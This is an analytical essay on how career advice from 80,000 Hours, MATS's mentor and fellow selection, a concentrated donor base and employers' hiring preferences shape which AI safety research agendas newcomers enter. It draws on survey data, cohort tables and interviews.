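Some of the exaggeration came from flawed survey data. 80,000 Hours had asked employers how much they valued recent hires, and later wrote that it should have been more skeptical of their answers. An employer who says a new hire is worth an enormous sum may be forgetting the senior staff time spent finding and training that person. It was reasonable for readers to infer from such figures that employers were desperate to hire.

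The essay calls the route from careful arguments to community norms "a very lossy one", and its own explanation is mostly social. People who give out advice and money in effective altruism tend to work at its organizations, so jobs there carry status. Each organization wants as many applicants as possible. Newcomers see everyone around them applying, conclude that it must be a good idea, and apply too, which makes the jobs more selective and therefore more prestigious.

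Its author had once believed that getting into AI safety would be easy, but had picked up that impression mostly from other students and could not remember 80,000 Hours ever saying so. It is therefore hard to blame the organization alone for what its audience believes, or for it to correct those beliefs with another article. In 2018 it published a post explaining that many high-impact jobs exist outside effective altruism organizations. A year later staff judged that the post had not been enough, and began covering the subject on the podcast and listing more such jobs.

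### The emphasis on AI from 2017 to 2019

The third case is the closest to the present one, and the only one with numbers. 80,000 Hours concentrated in 2017 on getting engaged readers into its top-priority careers. The number of new plan changes rated 10 rose from 19 to 50, and technical AI safety and other AI jobs were among the main destinations. AI was its top-ranked problem, but staff also wanted people to work on other threats to the long-term future, such as engineered pandemics. Many readers did not notice that wider aim. In November 2019 a post on the effective altruism forum described the organization as having "a single, narrow focus on recruiting people to AI safety".

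Early in 2020, Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours asked several highly engaged members of the community what they thought the organization believed, then asked his colleagues what they believed. The community members thought 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times more highly than staff did. They also thought it wanted about twice as large a share of the community's labor to go into AI as staff did.

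The poll was informal and covered only a handful of people, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. The direction of the error is more convincing, because the respondents followed 80,000 Hours closely and had every chance to learn its views. However, the poll measured only what they thought the organization believed. Nobody checked whether twice as many people had gone into AI as staff wanted, and readers can misjudge an organization's priorities without acting on that misjudgment.

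Readers seem to have inferred the organization's beliefs from how often it mentioned a subject. The same thing had already happened with "personal fit" (how likely someone is to excel at a particular job), which staff had always thought important but seldom wrote about. They later worried that readers had concluded it mattered little.

Staff decided against the obvious remedy, a blog post stating that most people in effective altruism should not be working on AI, because they remembered what had happened with earning to give. AI was still their top priority, and scaring people away from it would have been harmful. Instead, they took the milder steps of releasing a podcast episode with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had doubts about the community's focus on AI, and publishing longer lists of other promising problems and careers.

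By July 2022, 80,000 Hours thought its recent content was more likely to understate the importance of AI than to overstate it. The cautious correction may have gone too far, but staff were also growing more concerned about AI in those years. Either would produce the same gap between the content and staff's views.

People can also keep following advice after the staff who gave it have changed their minds. In early 2018, several AI safety researchers told 80,000 Hours staff that anyone going into technical safety should be capable of getting into one of the top three or so doctoral programs in machine learning. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten, without much confidence. By then, some of the people it had advised in 2017 were already following its older recommendations, and staff were too unsure of the new ones to suggest that they switch. Most were doing graduate work in machine learning,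 which at least left them with good alternatives. But views in the field change every year or two, so advice to start a doctorate can become outdated before the student finishes.

### What to expect from the refocus

In all three cases, people remembered the main idea but not the qualifications. Some readers of the 2025 announcement will probably do the same, taking "plausible by 2030" to mean that AGI is coming in 2030 and forgetting that staff still want some people to work on other problems.

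The multiples from 2020 are a poor guide to the size of the effect now. Engaged readers could overestimate by a factor of two how much labor staff wanted to go into AI because the real amount was moderate. An organization that has openly made AI its main focus leaves much less room for exaggeration, so readers' impressions should be closer to the truth than they were in 2019.

The exaggeration could instead affect which AI jobs people choose. If listeners judge a subject's importance by the number of episodes about it, a run of interviews about one research agenda could make it seem more important than the hosts intend. The earlier cases don't test this directly, because they were about whole causes and types of career. They are also a biased sample, because they come from a list of mistakes kept by staff, and nobody keeps a similar list of messages that readers understood correctly.

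80,000 Hours does not appear to have published any measurement of how the refocus has changed its readers' choices. The newest entry in its *Organisational reviews* covers the second half of 2025 and does not include one. The 2024 EA Survey was due to close almost three months before the refocus was announced, and there seems to have been no survey in 2025. A reader of Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of the 2024 results, asked why there was no 2025 survey.

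The available figures are hard to interpret. Visits to the 80,000 Hours website fell in late 2025, but the organization attributes this mainly to its marketing cuts. Total time spent on its content had more than doubled by mid-2025, mostly because of a few very popular videos. AI was also constantly in the news, so even a clear rise in the number of readers choosing AI careers would not show that the refocus had caused it.

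The effect of advising could be tested fairly easily. The organization receives about seven applications for every call, so it could compare applicants who only just got a call with those who only just missed one, looking up both groups on LinkedIn two or three years later. If the first group had gone into AI safety much more often, the calls would be the likely reason. This method would not work for the podcast or the website, because they are open to everyone.

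## How MATS decides which agendas receive newcomers

Career advice can persuade someone to work on AI safety, and a fellowship then assigns them to one part of it. MATS makes much of the choice between agendas before it considers applicants, when it decides which researchers will be mentors and how many fellows each will have.

MATS has to turn down many researchers who apply to be mentors. For the Winter 2024-25 cohort, which began in January 2025, 87 people applied and together asked for 223 fellows. MATS expected to take 80 fellows, so it could fill only just over a third of the requested places, even if every applicant was excellent.

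### The chain of trust

MATS calls its method a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisers, advisers rate would-be mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects. Staff have a say at every stage. They don't need to be experts in every branch of the field, as long as they can recognize people who are.

MATS originally chose mentors much more casually. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, told the podcast Into AI Safety in February 2026 that the mentors he picked for an early cohort in 2022 were researchers whose writing had influenced him and others who happened to spend time at the same office. That cohort had about 30 participants. When MATS received funding for 60, Kidd began to worry about steering a young field in the wrong direction, since the research a program emphasizes early on can shape what comes later. MATS responded by setting up a panel of experts,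 drawn from the people its main funder would consult.

For Winter 2024-25, MATS staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and formed a panel of the 12 who were available. The 12 came from AI safety nonprofits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. More than half of the people MATS most wanted were missing, so the panel's makeup partly depended on who had time.

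Advisers rated applicants from 1 to 10 and could also note their confidence in the rating, how many fellows the applicant should have, and any conflict of interest of their own. They mostly rated people in their own areas. The median applicant received four ratings, and all but one received at least three. With so few ratings, one adviser can change the outcome. An applicant with scores of 8, 7, 7 and 6 averages 7, but if the last adviser gives a 5 instead, the average drops to 6.75.

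That difference mattered because MATS generally accepted everyone rated 7 or higher. It also accepted some applicants rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because staff suspected that their panel had biases. For neglected areas, staff paid special attention to advisers who specialized in them. Staff based the cut-offs partly on having 80 places, so the bar would presumably have been lower with money for 150 fellows.

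A cut-off can turn a mild preference for one track into a large difference in who gets in, and the effect grows as competition for places raises the bar. Suppose ratings in two tracks follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, but advisers give one track an average of 6.5 and the other an average of 6. About 37% of applicants in the favored track will score above 7, compared with 25% in the other. If the bar rises to 8, the figures fall to 16% and 9%, so applicants in the favored track go from about 1.5 times as likely to clear the bar to about 1.7 times.

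The diversity band works against this. In the example, about half of each track falls between 5 and 7, so staff have plenty of room to balance the tracks. With 100 applicants in each, they would need only 12 extra mentors from the less favored track. MATS did not say how many mentors came from the band in Winter 2024-25, so it is unknown how far staff did this.

Staff then allotted places, again using the advisers' ratings, as well as their recommended numbers of fellows. For returning mentors, staff also used ratings from past fellows and MATS's research managers. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered, so staff gave more places to other mentors and turned to a waiting list. They also accepted one very prominent researcher who came forward late. The final cohort had 77 fellows.

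A high rating therefore helped a mentor get accepted and then get more fellows, and the same dozen people gave the ratings used in both decisions.

### What happened to each track

MATS sorted mentors into five tracks. Four correspond roughly to agendas already described: oversight and control, evaluations, interpretability, and governance. The fifth, agency, covered agent foundations and research on how AI systems might cooperate or learn human values. The last column of the table shows each track's share of fellows divided by its share of mentor applicants, so a figure above 1 means that the track had a larger share of fellows than of mentor applicants.

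| Track | Mentor applicants | Accepted mentors | Fellows | Fellow share ÷ applicant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 24 (31%) | 1.49 |
| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 17 (22%) | 1.36 |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 18 (23%) | 0.84 |
| Agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 10 (13%) | 0.74 |
| Governance | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 8 (10%) | 0.60 |

(The applicants add up to 86, one fewer than the total MATS gives.)

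Oversight and control had 1.2 times as many would-be mentors as governance (18 to 15), but three times as many fellows.

Interpretability's share fell mainly when MATS chose mentors. MATS accepted 29% of mentor applicants in interpretability, compared with 61% in oversight and control and 57% in evaluations. But the seven accepted interpretability mentors averaged 2.6 fellows each, more than mentors in any other track, which restored about half of the lost share.

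In governance and agency, by contrast, MATS accepted 40% of applicants, close to the overall rate of 44%, but governance mentors averaged only 1.3 fellows and agency mentors 1.7. The number of places per mentor affected how many newcomers these two tracks received much more than the acceptance rate did.

Most of the overall narrowing also came from the allotment of places. Oversight and control, evaluations and interpretability together accounted for 65% of the mentor applicants, 68% of the accepted mentors and 77% of the fellows. The choice of mentors changed the balance among these three tracks but raised their combined share by only about three points, while the allotment of places raised it by about eight.

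The differences in the last column may reflect the quality of the applicants as well as what advisers thought of each agenda. Interpretability was popular and may have attracted many people with little experience of supervising. If so, accepting 29% of them was good judgment. Average ratings for each track would help separate the two explanations, but not completely, because an adviser who thinks little of an agenda will probably also think less of the people who chose it.

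The differences in places are also ambiguous, because MATS published the total number of fellows that applicants wanted but not a breakdown by track. Governance researchers may have asked for only one fellow each, in which case the drop from 16% of mentors to 10% of fellows would not be evidence of anyone's opinion of governance.

The numbers are also small. At the average acceptance rate, interpretability would have had ten or eleven mentors instead of seven. If a mentor's track made no difference to their chances of acceptance, a gap at least as large as the one between interpretability and the other tracks combined would still occur about one time in ten. Three more governance fellows would have raised that track's share from 10% to almost 14%.

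We also can't tell how much of the result came from the advisers. After an earlier cohort that leaned heavily on interpretability, MATS planned both to introduce an advisory board and to shift its portfolio. Staff could have made that shift through the diversity band even if the advisers had been neutral.

### The advisers and their own fields

Six of the 12 advisers worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and six on interpretability. Five worked on evaluations or demonstrations of misaligned behavior, and five on governance or security. Three worked on oversight, and three on cooperative AI, value alignment or agent foundations. The numbers add up to more than 12 because most advisers chose several fields.

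Interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate of any track even though half the panel worked on it, so advisers do not appear to have simply favored their own fields. Specialists may judge work they know closely more harshly, or the applicants in that track may have been weaker. Either way, counting advisers by field is a poor way to predict which agendas will do well.

Having too few specialists in an area may be a bigger problem than having too many. Only one adviser worked on agent foundations, so an applicant in that area who received three ratings got at least two of them from advisers who worked on other things. MATS could give the specialist's rating extra weight, but then the agenda's future might depend largely on one person's opinion of a few colleagues.

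MATS at first published only these totals. A commenter objected that they were not enough to judge the process, since outsiders learn little about an adviser's judgment from knowing that the person has worked at an AI company or is interested in control. The commenter wanted MATS to name the advisers so that outsiders could form their own opinions and hold someone accountable. MATS replied that it had promised the advisers anonymity so that they could be frank about prospective mentors, as in academic peer review. The commenter answered that anonymous review is a fairly recent practice in science without a great record, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named.

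MATS took up roughly that suggestion. It later named ten of the 12 advisers in the comments, and the other two asked not to be named. All ten also advised on the Summer 2025 cohort, for which MATS named five more advisers. This seems a reasonable compromise, since advisers can be frank about applicants as long as their individual ratings stay private. But keeping the ratings private also means that nobody outside MATS can check whether advisers rated their own fields or friends more generously.

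Five of the ten advisers also appear in a provisional list of the cohort's mentors that MATS published in November 2024. Buck Shlegeris and Ethan Perez were mentors in oversight and control, Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey in interpretability, and Marius Hobbhahn in evaluations. None was in governance or agency, the two tracks that ended up with the fewest fellows.

Some overlap between advisers and mentors is hard to avoid in a field this small, because the people best able to judge mentors are often mentors themselves. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored their ratings of themselves. It took other conflicts into account but did not explain how. For example, Perez worked at Anthropic, and the provisional list included six other mentors from that company.

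Even a strict rule about conflicts of interest would not stop advisers from favoring people who share their taste in research. An adviser who has spent years on control presumably thinks it is important, and will tend to be impressed by control researchers at other organizations, even those they have no connection to. Advisers who are also mentors have a mild incentive problem too, because places are limited and they compete for fellows with the people they are rating. I know of no evidence that anyone acted on this, and for most of the advisers, a few extra fellows would hardly be worth risking their reputations.

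### Later cohorts and the growing role of staff

Competition to be a mentor has increased since then. MATS's *summer 2025* lists 115 applicants for that cohort, of whom 57 became mentors to 98 fellows. There were 275 applicants for summer 2026, and Kidd put the rejection rate at about 80%, which implies roughly 55 accepted mentors. MATS's published total of 100 is probably higher because some mentors joined later or because it counts each member of a team.

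The mix of agendas has also changed. In January 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd described the current cohort as about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security. Kidd was answering a question about mentors but may have meant fellows. Either way, oversight and control had fallen from around 30% to 18% in a year, after gaining the most in Winter 2024-25. Interpretability, which had lost the most mentors, had grown. The boundary between control and evaluations is unclear, so some of this may be relabeling, but the mentor pool still seems to have shifted between agendas.

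Governance has remained a small part of MATS. Kidd said that its share had hardly changed in two years, and that the selection committee has tended to rate governance researchers relatively low, even though many of its members are governance researchers. Kidd's explanation was that good governance research is harder to do because it is less obvious what anyone could act on. MATS also sees little need to favor governance beyond what the committee recommends, since GovAI and several other programs already specialize in it. This division of labor is sensible as long as those programs have enough places.

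Kidd compared MATS to an index fund, which spreads its money widely instead of betting on one view of the future. But an index fund buys shares in proportion to their market value, so its holdings shift as market values change. A program that allotted places strictly by expert ratings would likewise spread its places across many agendas, and its allocation would shift with each change in expert opinion.

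Staff now depart from the ratings quite often. For summer 2026, about 30 advisers reviewed the mentor applications. MATS accepted roughly the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40%, and staff decided on everyone in between. For returning mentors, they looked at ratings from past fellows and MATS staff. For new mentors, they listed the agendas they thought deserved a boost, including some long shots, and filled the other places on merit. Kidd told Into AI Safety that this middle group supplied about half of the accepted mentors.

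The advisers decide who is clearly in or out, and staff decide much of the rest. This can soften the effect of a shift in expert opinion, because staff can keep supporting an agenda that experts have come to favor less. It can also introduce another shift if staff change their minds about which agendas deserve extra support.

MATS's job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) compares the role to grantmaking. Three or four times a year, the manager will propose how to divide fellows among mentors and agendas, subject to approval from MATS's leaders. The manager will weigh the strength of the mentor, the importance of the agenda, portfolio strategy and value of information. The questions involved include whether MATS should support more work on control or on agent foundations.

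MATS's choices about where to place fellows matter a lot for an agenda as small as agent foundations. MATS now takes about 300 fellows a year, so one percentage point of its intake is three people.

Portfolio strategy means judging a mentor partly by what the rest of the cohort already covers. A tenth evaluations mentor may add less than a second mentor in a neglected area, even if the tenth is a better researcher. Value of information is the benefit of finding out whether something works. Suppose a standard stream produces 10 points of useful research per cohort, while an untried agenda has a one-in-five chance of producing 20 and otherwise produces 4. The new agenda averages 7.2, so the standard stream is better for a single cohort. Over six cohorts, however, MATS could try the new agenda once and then keep whichever proved better. If one trial showed which was better, the expected total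 would be about 67 points, compared with 60 for never trying the new agenda.

One trial may not be enough to judge an agenda. MATS can identify a bad supervisor from fellows' ratings after ten or twelve weeks, but it learns much less from them about whether an agenda will reduce the risks from AI. Kidd admitted that it is still hard to tell what would have happened without the program. Some of the checks also rely on the people they are meant to check. For instance, MATS counts how many alumni find jobs at the best organizations, and it judges which organizations are best partly by asking the committee that helped choose the mentors.

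According to MATS, fellows had to apply to the Winter 2027 cohort by September 6, 2026, about three weeks before the autumn cohort began. So whatever staff learn from the autumn streams will probably come too late to influence much of the winter mentor pool.

Staff can also change the range of research by adding tracks. MATS's *autumn 2026* lists seven, including "biosecurity" and "founding and field-building", which are both new. MATS has also regrouped its older tracks by type of work, so control, oversight, evaluations and interpretability now fall mostly under "empirical". Those areas accounted for 59 of the 77 fellows in Winter 2024-25. Figures for whole tracks would no longer show a shift among them.

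### How fellows and projects come together

Mentors make the next choice. They used to review their own applicants from the start, but in summer 2026 MATS introduced a central review, so mentors now choose from applicants MATS has already scored. They still look for different things. MATS (2026) found that mentors in interpretability streams put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skill, while mentors in control and oversight streams favored software engineering and soft skills.

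Choosing the right fellows is uncertain, even when the person choosing knows the research area well. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications accounted for between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows.

Fellows have some influence over which stream they join. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that, of the 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined one that wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list. A lower-ranked stream may still belong to the fellow's preferred agenda, but the available places clearly shaped what many fellows went on to study.

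The choice of project comes last, and streams handle it differently. One cybersecurity stream assigns the direction and lets fellows decide how to pursue it. In an agent foundations stream, mentor and fellow try to agree on a topic by the second week.

The stream run by Anthropic shows one way a company might choose. Applicants apply to all its mentors at once. When the program starts, researchers pitch projects, fellows spend about a week trying some out, and mentors and fellows are then matched. For the summer version, MATS described pitches from dozens of researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI.

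This arrangement delays the choice of agenda until the fellows arrive, so it can respond to a change of direction within weeks, faster than a program that fixes each mentor's topic months ahead. But the available projects are whatever those researchers currently want done, and many of them work for the same company. If that company changes its priorities, a large group of fellows could change direction with it, without an outside panel comparing the projects.

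GovAI gives fellows more control over what they research. Fellows in its Washington program carry out a project "of their choice" with a supervisor's guidance, according to GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026). No one needs to divide places among agendas in advance, although the choice of fellows and supervisors still limits which research gets done. Fellows can pursue unfashionable questions, but many newcomers will arrive with questions they picked up from the same podcasts, courses and advisers.

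## How funders and employers narrow the choice

Even a fellow who chooses their own question needs funding for the fellowship and a job afterwards, so the people who run programs consider what donors will support and what employers want.

### One large donor

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pays for much of the pipeline into AI safety jobs. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its *Our donors* page, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, more than £20 million of it from Coefficient Giving. The next-largest donor had given between £1 million and £2 million.

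MATS depends on the foundation even more. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists $20.9 million in cash gifts for 2025, of which $20.0 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving and its main funding partner, Good Ventures. In a November 2025 reply to the forum thread *What would your organisation do with extra funding*, Kidd called MATS "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that cost, MATS's 2025 gifts from other donors would pay for about 21 fellows.

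The 2024 list may be less varied than it looks. About 65% of the $6.2 million came directly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Another $1.5 million came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the charity that housed MATS before it became independent, and Coefficient Giving had given BERI $2.6 million to support MATS. If all of BERI's $1.5 million originally came from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's share in 2024 was about 89%.

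Many of the neighboring programs have the same donor. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave ERA $2.3 million for its AI fellowships, and its grants list also includes $1.6 million for the London Initiative for Safe AI. Most of this money comes from one team. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) that it has 11 staff, gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and funds MATS, 80,000 Hours, BlueDot, the Centre for Effective Altruism and many university groups.

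This donor helps fund most steps on the route of Marta, the invented newcomer from Porto: the BlueDot course, MATS and, if she went to 80,000 Hours for advice, her advising call. Her bootcamp, ARENA, relies on donors whom Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes as a tight circle close to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

In 2023 the foundation surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal reports that 60% named at least one program or organization that the team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%). Only six named MATS, which was still small in 2020 to 2022, the years the survey mostly covers. The 60% is probably too high for the whole field, because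 the foundation found some respondents through programs it funds, and respondents knew who was asking. However, they named their influences without being shown a list.

### How separate programs come to move together

In 2023 Kidd said that MATS's mentor portfolio was "somewhat conditioned" on its funders' preferences. Funders now have less direct influence over the choice of mentors, because decisions go through the adviser panel and MATS's own staff. However, MATS first drew that panel from people its main funder would consult, and it relies on that funder for nearly all its money. Even without instructions, staff at a program in that position can guess which plans will be easy to get funded, and they have to consider the next grant renewal.

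The same goes for staff at ERA, BlueDot or a university group, so programs with a common donor can change direction together without copying one another. Suppose the foundation's grantmakers decide too few people work on security. They can mention it in a call for proposals, in comments on a renewal, or when they introduce a program's director to a possible hire. Each program then adds some security work, and to an outsider the organizations seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

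The effect on the field could be large. In an invented example, nine equally sized programs each give some of their places to one agenda, and the share each gives typically changes by 5 percentage points from year to year. If the programs change independently, many of the changes cancel out, and the agenda's share of all places typically changes by only about 1.7 points. If all nine follow the donor, it changes by 5 points. More generally, the typical change in the combined share is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where σ is the standard deviation of one program's change, n is the number of programs and ρ is the correlation between any two programs. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined share changes by 3.7 points, so even partial influence would more than double the change.

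A donor who funds several programs could also widen the choice, and is better placed to do so than any single program. For example, a donor who reads every program's plans might notice that five are adding mentors in evaluations and none in agent foundations, and could pay one of them to add agent foundations instead.

Coefficient Giving looks for gaps and increasingly fills them itself. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its grantmakers, described this change in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (posted as lukeprog, 2026). The foundation used to rely more on applications and on renewing earlier grants. As its staff came to expect advanced AI sooner, they put more effort into deciding which organizations should exist and finding people to start them. They closed one open call for proposals to free up time for this. Their wish list includes a credible scorecard for AI companies and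 better tools for monitoring the written reasoning of AI models.

Through grantmakers, a change in timelines can fairly directly change what newcomers do. A few grantmakers revise their view of what work the field is missing, and a year later new organizations are hiring people to do it. This works well if the grantmakers are right. An open call at least gives someone they disagree with an obvious way to make the case.

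None of this proves that the donor caused any particular change of direction. People at 80,000 Hours, MATS and Coefficient Giving read the same research and watch the same AI systems improve, so they would often change their minds at about the same time anyway. A better test would be whether programs with other funders changed later or less. I don't know of anyone who has done that comparison, and there may be too few such programs to learn much from it.

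More money is coming, but the number of donors may overstate how many people are independently deciding what to fund. lukeprog expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026, plus additional money from dozens of other funders it advises. A program that replaces half its Coefficient Giving grant with money from one of those funders has two donors, but both may be relying on the same grantmaker's judgment. Money from other sources was scarcer, and trying to find it left some grantees with funding gaps.

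One alternative is regranting, in which a donor gives individuals a budget and lets them choose the grants. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, a little over 1% of what Bergal's team gave. Manifund's favorite success is a 2023 grant of $143,000 that helped start Timaeus, an interpretability organization. Kidd was one of the four regrantors behind it. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the foundation's largest AI safety grant. Manifund was raising money at the time of the report, so it had reason to pick its best case. Still, the case suggests that small donors can get a line of research started before the main donor is ready to fund it, though the research may need the main donor to grow.

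Manifund also expected large donations from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. This money would be more independent of Coefficient Giving if the new donors make their own choices, but it would come from people who have spent years absorbing the research priorities of those two companies.

### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The organizations, which MATS picked using its own knowledge of the field, included AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Teichman published a summary of impressions without counts, so readers can't tell how many people held a given view. The governance findings rest on especially few interviews. MATS also trains many of the people these organizations hire, which gives it an interest in the finding that fellowships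 are valuable.

The main complaint was a lack of senior people who could supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well, and an organization that grows too fast can use up its capacity to supervise. Many technical organizations therefore could not hire more juniors even when they had the money. They looked for people who could choose sensible problems and work on them with little help, which usually meant experienced researchers.

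A bad hire is expensive for an organization like that, so employers wanted strong evidence about each candidate. They gave the most weight to having worked with the person or to a recommendation from a researcher whose judgment they knew, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one interviewee complained, every professor describes their students as brilliant. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had vetted applicants for a new team, similarly told Transformer that a stranger from the internet has to go through a lot of checking that someone the team already knows can skip.

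A fellowship is valuable even if it teaches very little, because a known researcher has watched the fellow work for three months. Some employers thought three months was too short to distinguish people who are independent from those who do well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates, though the candidates would produce less research.

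References also affect which agenda a fellow can work on next. A mentor's recommendation matters most to people who know the mentor, many of whom work on similar problems. Suppose a fellow spends a year on interpretability and then decides that governance is more important. A governance employer may not know the mentor, so the fellow's best evidence loses much of its value. Teichman's interviewees suggested standard written evaluations covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. These might be more useful than a private recommendation to employers who don't know the mentor, but they would still need some idea of how generously the mentor usually rates people.

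### Iterators now, Connectors soon

MATS sorts people into three rough types. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage and support other people's research. Employers in the interviews strongly preferred Iterators for technical research and wanted more Amplifiers as their organizations grew.

But most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the everyday experimental work. Over two to five years, they expected to need fewer juniors for technical tasks. In late 2025, senior engineers were already getting more out of AI coding tools than juniors did, because they could recognize and reject badly designed code that juniors often accepted.

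This forecast makes choosing fellows harder. Someone who started at MATS in January 2026 and took a year's extension would be looking for a job in spring 2027, well over halfway through the two years. If the program had selected for the vacancies employers described in 2025, it would be training that person for a market those employers expected to shrink.

Programs still have good reasons to select for those vacancies. Employers' current needs are much easier to observe than their future ones, and a fellow who can't get a first job may never become a Connector. Connectors also take longer to develop, and it is hard to tell after twelve weeks whether a new idea is good. For a program that judges itself partly by its alumni's jobs, Iterators are the safer choice.

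Existing employers are also poorly placed to judge how many Connectors the field needs. As Teichman explained in the comments, most organizations begin with one Connector who has an agenda, and everyone else iterates on it. A founder with a backlog of experiments has little use for an employee who wants to start a different line of research. The organizations that would benefit most from new Connectors can't be interviewed because those Connectors haven't founded them yet.

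Demand for Iterators therefore favors agendas that already have employers. It tends to slow a move toward a new agenda, however promising, until someone founds an organization to work on it. The effect is weaker when the field moves from one established agenda to another, because a fast experimenter can probably switch from interpretability to evaluations more easily than a theorist who has spent five years building a framework for one of them.

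It is unclear how far to trust the two-year forecast. When a reader asked how well MATS's previous report, from May 2024, had held up, Teichman had not checked formally but thought the three types were still useful and the emphasis had shifted. Companies still wanted Iterators, though they admitted that AI would largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. They were looking for people who combined fast experiments with excellent judgment about what to try. Teichman thought such predictions get the direction right but are "subject to change".

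### Why MATS rejects mentors when the field lacks them

The word "mentor" refers to two quite different commitments, which helps explain how MATS can turn away most would-be mentors while the field is short of them.

A fellowship mentor typically spends a few hours a week with a fellow for about three months. MATS covers the costs and gives each fellow a dedicated research manager, who helps keep the project moving. MATS reports that the median mentor in its winter 2023-24 cohort credited these managers with helping the mentor get 10% more done. Mentors also get help with their own projects, one of the benefits they listed most often.

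An employer gets no such help. It has to pay the new person and find them useful work for years, and someone senior has to notice if they are going in the wrong direction. Suppose a fellow takes two hours of a mentor's time each week for twelve weeks, and a junior employee takes four hours of a manager's time each week for 48 weeks of the year. The fellow needs 24 hours in total, while the employee needs 192 in the first year and will still be there the next. A senior researcher can therefore reasonably ask MATS for two fellows while telling their own director that the team has no room for a junior employee.

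At MATS, the limit is the number of funded places and the standard that staff and advisers set for mentors. At many technical nonprofits, the first limit is how many people they can supervise. Some larger organizations told Teichman that they had the capacity to take more people, but that internal headcount rules stopped them. AI companies need experienced software engineers who know their systems to put safety research into their products, so they mostly move people over from other teams.

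The two shortages are partly linked. Mentors at MATS come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and other organizations that employ alumni, and mentoring fellows takes time they could spend with colleagues. Not every rejected mentor would be able to manage staff, either. Advisers probably turned some down because they doubted the mentors' research or ability to supervise.

More fellowship places will therefore do little for the field when employers can't hire the graduates. They will mostly add applicants for the same jobs, which lets employers be even choosier about experience and references. Extra research managers would help more if they could take over enough supervision for organizations to hire.

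### Projects that look good to employers

Fellows respond by trying to produce work they can show. MATS found that over 60% of fellows regarded their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the winter 2023-24 program. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has mentored at MATS, thinks this pressure distorts what they work on. Even if a mentor wants fellows to think carefully, a finished project that strangers can assess will do more for their careers.

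At a recent MATS cohort's poster session, Ngo thought that a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow. Ngo acknowledged that three months is a short time for deep scientific work, but few projects seemed even to be heading that way. Ngo had spent a three-month internship in 2017 thinking about AI safety. It produced a few blog posts and nothing an employer could easily assess, but Ngo believes it encouraged deeper thinking later. For a subsequent MATS cohort, Ngo picked people who seemed happy to do the same without feeling much pressure to produce a paper.

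If employers really trust references more than publications, the pressure to publish should be weaker than fellows think. A mentor such as Ngo could tell an employer that a fellow had spent three months thinking unusually well. But such a reference helps only if the mentor is well known to the employer, and fellows can't be sure in advance where they will apply. A paper gives them something to show employers who don't know their mentor. This favors agendas in which someone can run an experiment and write it up in twelve weeks, which is much easier in evaluations than in agent foundations.

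### Researchers and everyone else

Chris Clay argued in 2025 that the whole pipeline selects too heavily for research. Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety. Only three were for other kinds of work, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet the leaders Clay spoke to broadly agreed that research was not the field's most neglected need. An earlier survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the top skills to recruit for.

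Clay thinks the imbalance reinforces itself. A person who is good at research and outstanding at advocacy may fail to get a research fellowship and leave the field. Those who stay see that research is the established route, so they keep applying for fellowships instead of writing to organizations that need other skills. Employers then treat a fellowship as proof of commitment, even for jobs that involve no research. Clay imagines two candidates for a senior management post. One went through MATS and was promoted from researcher to research manager, while the other has a business degree and years of experience managing people at a technology company. Clay expects many employers to see the first as more committed to the mission, although MATS was a normal step in that person's career.

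An experienced hiring manager replied that the first candidate was probably the better choice, but for a different reason. The hiring manager argued that a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, but a manager without technical training may never learn enough to set a research team's priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having tried to teach mathematics to non-technical staff, all of whom dropped out. The hiring manager also thought that showing commitment was easy, and had hired people with less obvious ties to the community than either candidate, but conceded that MATS gives applicants an advantage because employers know what doing well there looks like.

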